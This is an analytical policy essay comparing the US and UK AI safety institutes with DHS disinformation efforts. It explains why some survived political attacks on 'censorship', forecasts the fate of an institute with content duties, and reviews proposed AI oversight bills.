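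So the halt seems to have applied mainly to the center's reports on particular models. Those reports were the public's best means of checking whether officials were judging speech. The reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are still the strongest evidence against the censorship charge, and nobody can produce the same evidence about tests whose results stay inside the government. The White House finished its new framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

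### Britain's institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government said the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the unlikely but extreme possibility that people would lose control of AI. The institute's public mission therefore included misinformation from the beginning, unlike the American institute's.

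On February 14, 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. These statements could both be true if bias and misinformation had been a small part of the work.

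Some research close to the subject continued. In 2025 researchers from the institute and several universities published a large experiment that tested how well chatbots could change people's minds about British political issues and rated the accuracy of the chatbots' claims. The ratings required judgments about political statements, but the researchers were measuring a risk, not telling a company or a user what to say.

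There is little sign that a domestic campaign against censorship caused the change. British free-speech campaigners had attacked the Counter Disinformation Unit, which reported people's posts to platforms, and the Online Safety Act, which regulates what platforms do about harmful content. The AI institute did neither and angered them much less. Labour, in power by 2025, had kept the disinformation unit, which a government responding to domestic pressure would more likely have changed first.

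Pressure from Washington is a better explanation, though the evidence is circumstantial. A promise that a testing body will stay away from "freedom of speech" makes most sense if someone has suggested that it might not. On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not let its AI become a tool of censorship. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration that day, and Britain said the text did not do enough to address national security or clarify how countries would govern AI. Three days later, Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, on the same day that Vance accused Britain and other European countries of retreating from free speech in a speech there.

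The British government also had its own reasons for the new name. The institute had recruited people with security backgrounds since its early days, and "security" described much of their work. The change made this clearer to other departments and to the AI companies whose cooperation the institute needed.

Whatever the reason for the change, it did not weaken the British institute. The American center's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the AP. Transformer, which counted the loan, reported that the British institute had almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In their safety documents for the GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable models, OpenAI and Anthropic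 credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and did not credit CAISI with any.

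## Which features did the AI institutes share with the two DHS efforts?

The AI institutes resembled the two DHS efforts mostly in how governments set them up. The main differences were in what their staff did and who wanted them to continue. The table describes both institutes as they were before their governments renamed them.

| Feature | The board | CISA's disinformation work | US institute, 2024 | UK institute, 2023 |
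|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statute | None | None for this work, though an act created the agency | None | None |
| Terms for harm | MDM | MDM | "Safety", including discrimination | From bias and misinformation to loss of control |
| Contact with companies | Planned | Regular meetings and forwarded posts | Voluntary testing agreements, under a department that controls chip exports | Voluntary testing |
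| Outside partners | Planned | Researchers and a federally funded nonprofit | Consortium of more than 280 organizations | Outside research groups |
| Party in power at launch | Democratic | Republican | Democratic | Conservative |
| What it judged | False claims affecting DHS's work (planned) | People's posts | Models' abilities and safeguards | Models' abilities, safeguards and social effects |
| Closeness to elections | Announced six months before midterms | Its main purpose | None in its published tests | No election duties |
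| What companies wanted | No known support | Cooperated, with no known campaign to keep it | Dozens asked Congress to make it permanent | Leading developers agreed to testing |
| Security work | Smuggling and foreign disinformation | Foreign influence, mixed with domestic speech | Hacking and biology | Hacking and biology |
| Name | Suggested control of speech | Bureaucratic | "Safety" | "Safety" |
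| Leader | Nina Jankowicz, an outspoken commentator | Brian Scully, little known | Elizabeth Kelly, little known | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor |
| Outcome | Abolished within four months | Staff removed in 2025 | Renamed, with its security tests kept | Renamed and well funded |

Four bodies are too few to prove that any one feature decided the outcome. A feature deserves more weight if the decision-makers mentioned it or it separates the bodies that lasted from those that did not.

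### Legal basis and party

Neither the board nor the US institute had a basis in statute. Mayorkas could therefore end the board on his own authority, which makes it an obvious warning against working without a statute. The US institute nevertheless outlasted the executive order it was meant to help carry out.

Congress established CISA by statute, which helps explain why the agency survived. The act did not mention the disinformation team, so it gave the team little protection. In the 2021 memo published by the Office of Senator Grassley, DHS officials Silvers and Vinograd wrote that CISA had "limited authority" to collect information on disinformation about critical infrastructure. The act also did not prevent DHS from cutting security services that were well within CISA's mission.

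The lack of a statute therefore makes a body easier to change, but does not explain why an official would want to change it. Lutnick gave the US institute a new name and new tasks with a single announcement. Supporters had tried to prevent this in 2024, when committees in both chambers approved bills to write the institute into law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Cantwell, who sponsored the Senate bill, said it and several others "got stuck in the lame duck", the session after the November election.

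The party in power does not explain the different outcomes well either. The first Trump administration started CISA's work on false information and the second ended it, while the Biden administration abolished its own board. The US institute continued after a Republican administration replaced a Democratic one. The change of president in 2025 explains when CISA's team and the institute came under review, but not why only the institute continued.

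### Broad terms, names and leaders

The breadth of the word "safety" made the US institute easier to attack. Dean Ball, a policy analyst skeptical of most AI regulation, argued this in March 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. He wrote that the Biden administration's idea of AI safety was "hopelessly broad", covering everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to human extinction, which he thought made the whole subject polarizing. He blamed this broad idea for episodes such as Google's Gemini model producing images of black Founding Fathers, but did not connect these to anything the institute had done. A few months earlier, in a passage quoted by Basu, he had written that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as a progressive cause or "big tech censorship."

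But an institute could survive even if its mission was defined in broad terms. The public mission of Britain's institute included misinformation from the start, and the government responded by narrowing the mission.

Officials seem to have cared less about the US institute's name than the renaming suggests. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on May 29 that the administration was considering a title that kept the word "safety", and that an early draft of the press release left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. The administration probably would not have considered that title if it had found the word unacceptable, though the name Lutnick announced five days later left it out. Some supporters also disliked the old name. Brookings called it a misnomer because safety is only one of the qualities that make an AI system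 trustworthy, and because the word made people think of science fiction.

The board's name did more damage because "Disinformation Governance" sounded like a plan to govern what people said. A critic could compare the board to the Ministry of Truth without having read its charter. Although a name like that can speed up an attack, choosing a dull one gives little protection, since CISA's disinformation team had bureaucratic names and still lost everyone in its core group.

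The same is true of leaders. Jankowicz had stated her opinions publicly for years, so opponents had plenty to search, and within days she was the main subject of the coverage. Kelly attracted no comparable attention, although the Media Research Center named her on its list of "censorship initiatives". Scully was no better known than Kelly before lawyers questioned him, but that did not save his team.

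### Contact with companies and outside partners

All four bodies dealt with companies informally or planned to. The board's planned meeting with Twitter cannot have caused its pause, because the senators published the briefing notes almost three weeks after the pause. CISA's contacts with platforms matter much more, because the claims against the agency in *Missouri v. Biden* were based on them.

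On paper, the US institute's contacts were at least as risky as CISA's. It met developers privately about unreleased products, and its parent department could restrict their chip supply. The Trump administration nevertheless expanded this part of its work. In June 2025 the Commerce Department made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The Disinformation Governance Board's charter had given the board a similar role for false information, which Grassley and Hawley had cited as a reason for alarm. At a gala on the evening of the renaming, Lutnick described CAISI as a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations,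 some of them on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026).

Private contact with companies caused a lot of trouble for CISA and little for the institute, probably because the consequences fell on different people. When CISA forwarded a post to a company, the user who wrote it risked losing it and had not agreed to anything. When the institute tests a model, the developer has agreed to the test and bears most of the direct consequences. Chatbot users could still lose access to some answers as a result, as Cruz feared, but they would rarely notice.

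The two DHS efforts also differed in their use of outside partners. In its planning document on Ukraine, DHS suggested that outside groups could sometimes counter false information better than the department could, because of what they were able and allowed to do. A suspicious reader could take this as a plan to have private groups do what DHS could not lawfully do itself. CISA's partners did choose posts and report them to platforms.

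The institute's consortium had a looser purpose. NIST opened it to any organization interested in AI safety that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. FedScoop wrote in 2026 that the consortium's activities had been unclear since the beginning. That is a fair complaint about its usefulness, but the lack of clarity also left critics with little to cite beyond the membership list. Cruz attacked two of the members, but NIST kept the group and renamed it.

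### What each body judged

The bodies that dealt with what people said did worst. The two AI institutes mostly measured what products could do, and both lasted. Some of the people who shaped the US institute's future thought this difference was important, but the pattern has two exceptions.

DHS cut much of CISA's penetration testing and building inspection work, even though it did not require anyone to judge speech. So avoiding judgments about speech is not enough to protect an office. But this work was for elections, and CISA had contradicted Trump about the 2020 election. The US AI institute had neither disadvantage, because it did not exist in 2020 and had published nothing about elections.

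The other exception is CAISI's testing of Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party narratives. This work requires judgments about political statements, but it has not revived the censorship charge. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants much more money for CAISI, counts tests for party propaganda among the basic evaluations that even a small version of the center should run. Judging content seems much less dangerous for an office when the content comes from a foreign rival's product than when it comes from American voters. A foreign focus did not protect the FBI and State Department units on foreign propaganda, but critics accused those units of reaching American speech as well.

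### Who wanted the US institute kept

The institute had an unusual amount of organized support. In July 2024, more than 45 technology organizations asked Congress to make it permanent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, then under Democratic control. In October, ITI, a technology trade association, and ARI, a group that advocates AI safeguards, sent congressional leaders a similar letter with more than 60 signatories (ITI and ARI, 2024). The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as the defense contractors Lockheed Martin and Palantir and the National Retail Federation, whose members mostly buy AI rather than build it. The signers wanted the institute to test models before release and warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules.

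NIST, the institute's parent agency, also had Republican supporters. Senator Mike Rounds, a co-leader of the Senate AI Caucus, told Basu in December 2024 that NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services to every part of government.

The institute's supporters spoke up again when NIST staff faced dismissal in early 2025. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped lead the October letter, wrote to Lutnick and to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, to support it. Several trade associations then warned Lutnick against shrinking NIST and reminded him that its AI work had begun in Trump's first term (FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball*). The institute narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk.

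The trade associations' letter can't have caused that escape, because they sent it after NIST had dismissed about 70 people and spared most of the rest. Lutnick had already called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" at his January confirmation hearing, where he said he wanted a light-touch approach to AI based on standards, like the one the government used for cybersecurity. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, quoted these remarks as a reason to doubt that Lutnick would want the institute gutted.

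The clearest request from the security side came on May 23, 2025, eleven days before the renaming. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025), urged Lutnick to give the institute a larger role. They praised its technical expertise, industry partnerships and testing experience. They wanted it to assess the most advanced Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft of their technology and prepare for surprises.

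Lutnick's task list for CAISI included the letter's first two requests almost exactly. The letter may not have caused this, since DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed much of Washington in January and his staff could have reached the same idea independently. But in the letter, a Republican committee chairman was asking for a bigger institute while other Republicans were calling it a censor. Among other dangers, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi mentioned that Chinese law shaped DeepSeek's answers, so they were also inviting the institute to look at content.

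This support continued at a House hearing in January 2026, where Obernolte praised the center's DeepSeek report and called the center a "critical hub for technical AI expertise within our government", according to the transcript in *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026). Babin, the chairman of the full committee, described the center as part of the defense against Chinese espionage and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

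The president's budget requests are stronger evidence than speeches. For fiscal year 2027, Trump requested $27 million for CAISI, nearly twice its 2026 funding by IFP's count. The increase would pay for rapid testing of advanced models and evaluations of Chinese ones. In the same budget, he asked Congress to end CISA's election security program. He had proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million a year earlier, so the CAISI request didn't reflect general support for NIST.

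Neither DHS effort had comparable backing. Platforms cooperated with CISA but stressed their independence when the Senate committee asked about that cooperation. Two associations of state election officials had advised CISA to stop working on false information. State officials from both parties wanted CISA's other election services but could not save them. Support seems to matter more when it comes from people whose goals the administration shares.

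There are also reasons to discount companies' support somewhat. Cruz treated it as a reason for suspicion, and a company that depends on the Commerce Department for export licenses might hesitate to criticize one of its offices. The industry was not unanimous, either. Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not joined the consortium, according to Meyer, though xAI agreed to testing in 2026.

### Little content work, or powerful friends?

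The institute may have survived because it did so little content work that the censorship charge never really fit. It may instead have survived because industry and security officials wanted its tests and would have protected it even if the charge had fit. Most of the evidence is consistent with both explanations, because the tests its allies valued were also the work that least involved judging speech.

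Ball's essay is the best evidence for the idea that the institute survived because it did no content work. He wrote that many people in Washington believed the institute was making AI "woke" or censoring its output, but that he knew of no institute publication that fit this description. In his view, NIST was the part of government preoccupied with bias and misinformation. He thought the Biden administration had attached "divisive and unrelated topics" to AI safety, but that it would be wrong to destroy the institute's work for that reason.

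Ball soon spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours. The plan makes the same division as his essay. It gives CAISI more work and directs NIST to remove references to misinformation from its framework. But even Ball did not defend the institute only on the ground that it avoided content. He also argued that the government needed to know whether AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and that rebuilding this ability elsewhere would waste effort.

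Lutnick's announcement is harder to reconcile with the idea that the institute was spared because it did little content work. He made the decision before the White House published the plan, and he accused the old institute of censorship when he announced it. He may have believed the accusation and kept the institute anyway, or he may have made it to help Republicans accept a Biden-era office. He justified keeping the center by citing security and innovation, not its record on speech.

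NIST's risk framework is a rough test of the same question, because critics objected specifically to its content. In February 2026, trade groups for technology, banking, car and cable companies asked Lutnick not to change it. *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that lobbyists said they feared the administration would cut parts it considered "woke", after companies had spent time and money following the guidelines. NIST has still not published its revision, which is consistent with industry being able to protect even disputed content, but also with ordinary delay.

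Industry support protected only some of the institute's work. In 2025 the institute lost its assignments on discrimination and on authenticating AI-generated content, which companies had not campaigned for in their October letter. It kept the work they had asked for, which was testing how safe and resilient AI systems were.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted to remove the disputed content but keep the testing. At the January 2026 hearing, he welcomed the replacement of the old institute and the removal of references to misinformation from NIST's framework, saying that "political rhetoric" corrupted the agency's scientific work (Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026)). He also supported the center's mission and said that Americans needed to trust that someone had tested the AI they used. But IAPP reported that he would not say Congress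 should write the center into law. Without such a law, the administration could still reshape the center.

The administration most likely kept the institute because it had allies and because security testing was needed. Keeping it was probably easy because little of its work involved content, so Lutnick could drop the disputed assignments and still have a working institute. CISA's disinformation team could not have continued without its disputed work, because that was all it did.

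Concern about dangerous AI has since moved even Cruz, the institute's chief critic. In 2025 he called proposals such as the bill to authorize the institute a "wolf in sheep's clothing". By September 2026 he was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

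## How far can these cases predict the fate of an AI institute with content duties?

These cases are a fairly good guide to which part of an AI institute with content duties would be in danger, but a poor guide to whether the whole institute would close. Attacks mostly targeted work that involved judging lawful speech, while the fate of the rest of each body depended on who held power and who wanted its other work. Political scientists have followed hundreds of federal agencies over decades, and their findings are a useful check on conclusions drawn from so few cases.

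### How often American agencies end

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) concluded that they nearly are. Kaufman used lists for 1923 and 1973 to examine 421 organizations and found that only 27 had ended. Even in the 1923 group, about 85 percent still existed fifty years later. But an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 would be on neither list, so the method favored durable agencies, as Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination*.

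Lewis followed 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis himself wrote 62 percent. He estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. In his model, a baseline rate h₀(t), which depends on the agency's age t, is multiplied by the effects of politics and origin:

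h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(0.52P + 0.67U − 0.73S + other factors)

P is 1 when the president belongs to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. U is 1 when one party controls both the presidency and Congress, and S is 1 when Congress created the agency by statute. A president from a different party raises the risk by about two-thirds, and unified government roughly doubles it. Agencies created by statute have about half the risk of those created by executive action.

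The formula wrongly ranks the US AI institute as being at higher risk than the board. The board had a friendly president and a unified government, which together give about twice the baseline risk. In 2025 the institute also faced a unified government, but with an unfriendly president, which gives about 3.3 times the baseline. Neither body had a statute, yet the board closed within months and the institute is still open.

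Two cases can't refute a finding about averages, and Lewis would probably have left out both bodies because he excluded advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too small for the government's official manual. But the two cases suggest that a body's work and allies can matter more than the political conditions he measured.

Those conditions are about to change. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In Lewis's estimates, agencies face lower risk under divided government. Divided government protects the institute mainly from abolition by Congress, since the commerce secretary can still reorganize it alone.

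An agency's risk of being terminated also depends on its age. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk starts low, rises and then falls, contrary to an older theory that it is highest just after an agency's creation and declines steadily. They used a revised version of Lewis's data, in which 227 of 398 agencies had ended. They put the peak at five years in one passage and at twelve in another, and their models are compatible with either.

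Their explanation is that politicians mostly hear about an agency when something goes wrong. Because closing an agency is costly and hard to undo, they wait until they have seen enough failures. The US institute turned three in November 2026, so the years when it is most at risk of closure may still be ahead. The board does not fit this pattern, because Mayorkas paused it before it had much of a record.

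### Why a few failures prove little

The board and CISA's disinformation team are well known because they failed. An office that deals with false claims for years without a scandal attracts few hearings and few reporters. DHS components did such work for nearly a decade before the board drew attention to it. No complete list of these offices exists, so the share that survives is unknown.

The 2025 cuts are also hard to attribute to any one cause, because the administration was shrinking most of the civilian government at the time.

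The American bodies also all worked under the First Amendment, which gave their critics a constitutional argument that British critics lacked. But politics also affects whether British agencies survive. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies created by earlier ministers, especially those that received heavy media coverage. Missing performance targets did not make closure more likely. The Counter Disinformation Unit survived critical media coverage in 2023, so even this larger study could not have reliably predicted its future.

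### Four conditional forecasts

Suppose the Commerce Department tells the US institute to judge what American chatbots say on domestic political subjects, and a president whose party opposes the task then takes office. The forecasts in the table cover that president's first two years.

| Outcome | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The institute loses the contested task | Very likely | It still does the task in the same form |
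| It gets a new name | Likely, unless a statute fixes the name | The administration ends the task but keeps the name |
| The task changes political direction | About as likely as not | No federal body tests chatbots for the faults the new president complains of |
| The institute closes | Unlikely if the administration wants its security tests, likely if it does little except judge content | A president who wants the tests closes it anyway, or an institute that only judges content survives |

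The record of the AI institutes best supports the forecast that an institute would lose only the contested task. The American institute lost its work on discrimination but kept its tests for hacking and biological dangers, and the British one said it would stop focusing on bias. CISA also survived the loss of its disinformation team, but it lost penetration testing for election offices too, so an institute may also lose related work on the same subject. NIST's ARIA program is evidence against this forecast, because NIST continued it despite the Senate majority's attack on it as censorship, though its pilot had tested only apolitical subjects such as television spoilers, meal plans and travel advice.

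A new name is easy to predict and does not mean much. Both AI institutes and Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit were renamed, while CISA, whose name is in its statute, was not. Lewis does not count a simple renaming as the end of an agency. *Organizational Demography* includes the opposing view that even a name change is a significant act of political control. That view fits the American renaming of June 2025, which came with new tasks, much better than the one in September 2026.

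An institute's content work can change political direction instead of ending, which is the outcome the censorship debate gives the least reason to expect. The Trump administration asked the institute's consortium to reduce "ideological bias", had CAISI test Chinese models for party narratives and ordered agencies to buy "truth-seeking" AI. If opponents of "misinformation" work had objected to any official judgment of truth, they would have ended such work and left the subject alone.

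The White House budget office followed up in December 2025 by giving agencies until early March 2026 to make sure their AI was truthful and did not favor "ideological dogmas", MeriTalk reported. Senator Blackburn, an early critic of DHS's disinformation work, has proposed writing similar standards, including historical and scientific accuracy, into law.

CISA's team and the FBI's task force are evidence against this forecast, because the administration closed them outright. But both dealt with what people and foreign governments posted online. A chatbot is a product that the government buys and tests, which gives a new administration more reason to keep the testers and change what they test for.

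Abolition is the hardest outcome to predict. The board, CISA's team and the Global Engagement Center worked almost entirely on false or hostile information, and all three ended. CISA and the US institute also did other work that the administration wanted, and both survived.

A case from outside the speech debate suggests that technical expertise may not be enough to protect an institute. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science until Republicans won a majority and closed it in 1995. They said they were saving money, but Carpenter and Lewis note that many also resented its expansion beyond its original charter into subjects such as health care.

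### An example: chatbots' answers about voting

Congress might give the institute a content duty such as testing what chatbots tell people about how to vote. The testers would ask several leading chatbots the same questions, compare the answers with official election rules and publish an error rate for each company.

Voting logistics is about the safest content duty an institute could have, because registration deadlines and polling hours have official answers and a voter who gets the wrong one may lose the chance to vote. People would first argue about the institute's answer key, which could be out of date because legislatures and courts sometimes change election rules shortly before a vote.

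Voters also ask whether mail ballots are secure, and the parties disagree on the answer. Even the Election Integrity Partnership, which covered only voting and election results, often found no outside fact-check to rely on.

Ranking companies would cause more trouble. In 2026, the administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. If the institute had then published a ranking that put Anthropic's Claude last, many people would have suspected retaliation, however careful the testers were. Under a Democratic president, a bad score for Elon Musk's xAI would raise the same suspicion.

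Private contact would raise a further objection, because if officials discussed the results with a developer before publishing them, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had also asked for particular answers. A developer might respond by making its chatbot refuse every question about elections, which would reduce wrong answers but also withhold many correct ones.

A more careful design could meet most of these objections:

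- The institute asks only questions that state law or an election office has already answered, and state officials from both parties approve the key.
- It publishes its scoring rules before the test and the questions afterwards.
- It tests the version of each chatbot that voters use, and counts refusals separately from errors.
- Companies and the public get the results at the same time, and officials do not ask for any changes.

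NIST already checked travel advice for factual errors in ARIA's pilot, and checking whether a chatbot gives voters the right polling place is a similar task.

The loss of CISA's penetration tests for election offices suggests that even this version might not last. A later administration could keep the chatbot test but add questions about how common voter fraud is, with an answer key that matches its own views. The institute would be less exposed to these risks if it wrote the test method and let states, universities or nonprofits run the test.

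### Which protections would help

A statute would make abolition less likely. Carpenter and Lewis's estimates imply that agencies with a statute face about a third of the risk faced by agencies that began by executive order. Agencies that began by departmental order, as the board did, face about two-thirds of that risk. The statute's own effect may be smaller than these averages suggest, because an agency needs broad support to get through Congress.

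In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) warned that a statute alone does not guarantee an agency's survival, because a new majority can change the law. He found that agencies lasted longer when Congress also limited the president's control over them, for example by giving their leaders fixed terms or requiring party balance among them. In 1938 Senator Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate waterways for this reason, saying transportation should be "no political football". The commission, which was independent of any cabinet department, lasted until 1995.

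One proposal would leave the AI institute under much closer presidential control. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft that would write CAISI into law and have the commerce secretary appoint its director. Unless the law also fixed the director's term, the White House could remove the next director as quickly as it removed Collin Burns, who served for four days.

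A narrow remit would do more to answer the censorship charge, because it limits what critics can reasonably fear. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the safety part of the same draft responds to worries about catastrophic risk and national security, and those subjects seldom require judging opinions. But the limits would have to be in the statute. If a department only announces them, the next secretary can replace them with another announcement, as Lutnick did.

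The Senate Commerce Committee majority recommended that Congress make agencies' communications with private organizations more transparent where they may affect Americans' speech. Public logs of contacts with companies are among its more useful ideas. An AI institute could publish the date, company and subject of each contact, and whether officials had asked for a change in a model's answers, while withholding details that would help attackers. The log would also help an institute show that it had done nothing wrong, but it would not be complete proof because officials could leave out a call.

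The majority also wants platforms to have a way to report jawboning. Extending this to AI developers makes sense, because a developer would know about a threat long before its users did. The reports should go to someone outside the Commerce Department, which controls the export licenses that some companies need. Even then, a company might keep quiet to protect its business, or might report an embarrassing test result as if it were a threat.

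The majority also recommends guidelines to stop officials "influencing" platforms' moderation of protected speech, which is too broad a standard to copy. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court prohibited coercion but left officials free to persuade. If Congress applied the broader standard to AI, an institute might be unable to publish error rates in the hope that developers would fix the errors. The order against "woke AI" would also be hard to defend, since its purpose is to influence models' output.

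The majority wanted guardrails for CAISI in place before Congress considered any new AI regulation, but its recommendation does not define them. A ban on "misinformation" work would not be enough, because an administration could continue the same work and call it neutrality. A better rule would forbid officials from asking developers to change lawful answers on political subjects, whichever side the answers favor. These protections are better at preventing abuse than at preserving a content duty, because none of them would force a hostile president to assign staff to it.

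### The bills of late 2026

Three proposals would make these protections more important. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.
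- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organizations to check models.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let CAISI make developers limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

Hashim and colleagues mention neither a duty to judge political or medical statements nor a safeguard specifically for speech in any of the three. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also mention neither in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. They promise due process, and the dangers they name are to public safety, infrastructure and national security. Summaries like these are weak evidence about the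 bills themselves, because a content duty could follow from how a bill defines "safety" or "harm". The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives its purpose as federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, which is broad enough that the definitions matter a great deal.

That July version did include some protection against arbitrary orders. A developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the commerce secretary had to justify an emergency restriction, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), such an order would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. If the revised bill keeps these rules, they would make it harder for an official to use a vague threat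 of emergency action to get different answers from a chatbot, even though they were not written about speech.

If an institute could block a model, developers would also be more likely to hear a threat in anything else its staff said, as happened with the regulator's authority in *Vullo*. In 2025, CAISI could comment on a chatbot's political answers but could not stop its release. Under the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator working inside the company could make the same comment on behalf of a department with the power to block the release. An institute with this much power should have fewer content duties than CAISI has now, and preferably none.

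Delay is another risk, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the second half of 2027, the next president could take office before or shortly after the measures took effect, and the first officials to apply them might not be the ones its drafters had in mind.

### Who would study the harms?

Taking content duties away from the institute has a drawback. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can stop someone from voting, even if no federal official is allowed to investigate it. Some alternatives to the institute are also weaker than in 2020. The National Science Foundation has ended many grants for misinformation research, and the Stanford Internet Observatory has lost most of its staff.

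However, much of this research does not require the government to decide which opinions are acceptable. An institute can test whether a model can impersonate an election official or run thousands of fake accounts, without ruling on the content of their posts. In the British institute's study of political persuasion, researchers also rated the accuracy of the chatbots' claims. An American institute could measure persuasion and leave the accuracy ratings to universities.

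Testing chatbots for wrong answers about voting does not require a federal body either. Nonprofits and journalists can question public chatbots and publish the errors they find without any power over the companies. They usually lack access to unreleased models and to records of what voters ask. Developers could give them some access to both under published terms. State election offices could also help by publishing their rules in a form that chatbots can easily process.

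If an AI institute had no content duties, some harms would have no federal body to study them. Nobody at the institute would check whether a popular chatbot misrepresents a disputed study of vaccines, for example, and some people would probably be worse off as a result. But a federal rating of those answers would be among the first things a hostile administration ended or rewrote. A dispute over the rating could also make developers and members of Congress less willing to trust the institute's tests for hacking and biological weapons, which outside groups would find much harder to replace than the rating.
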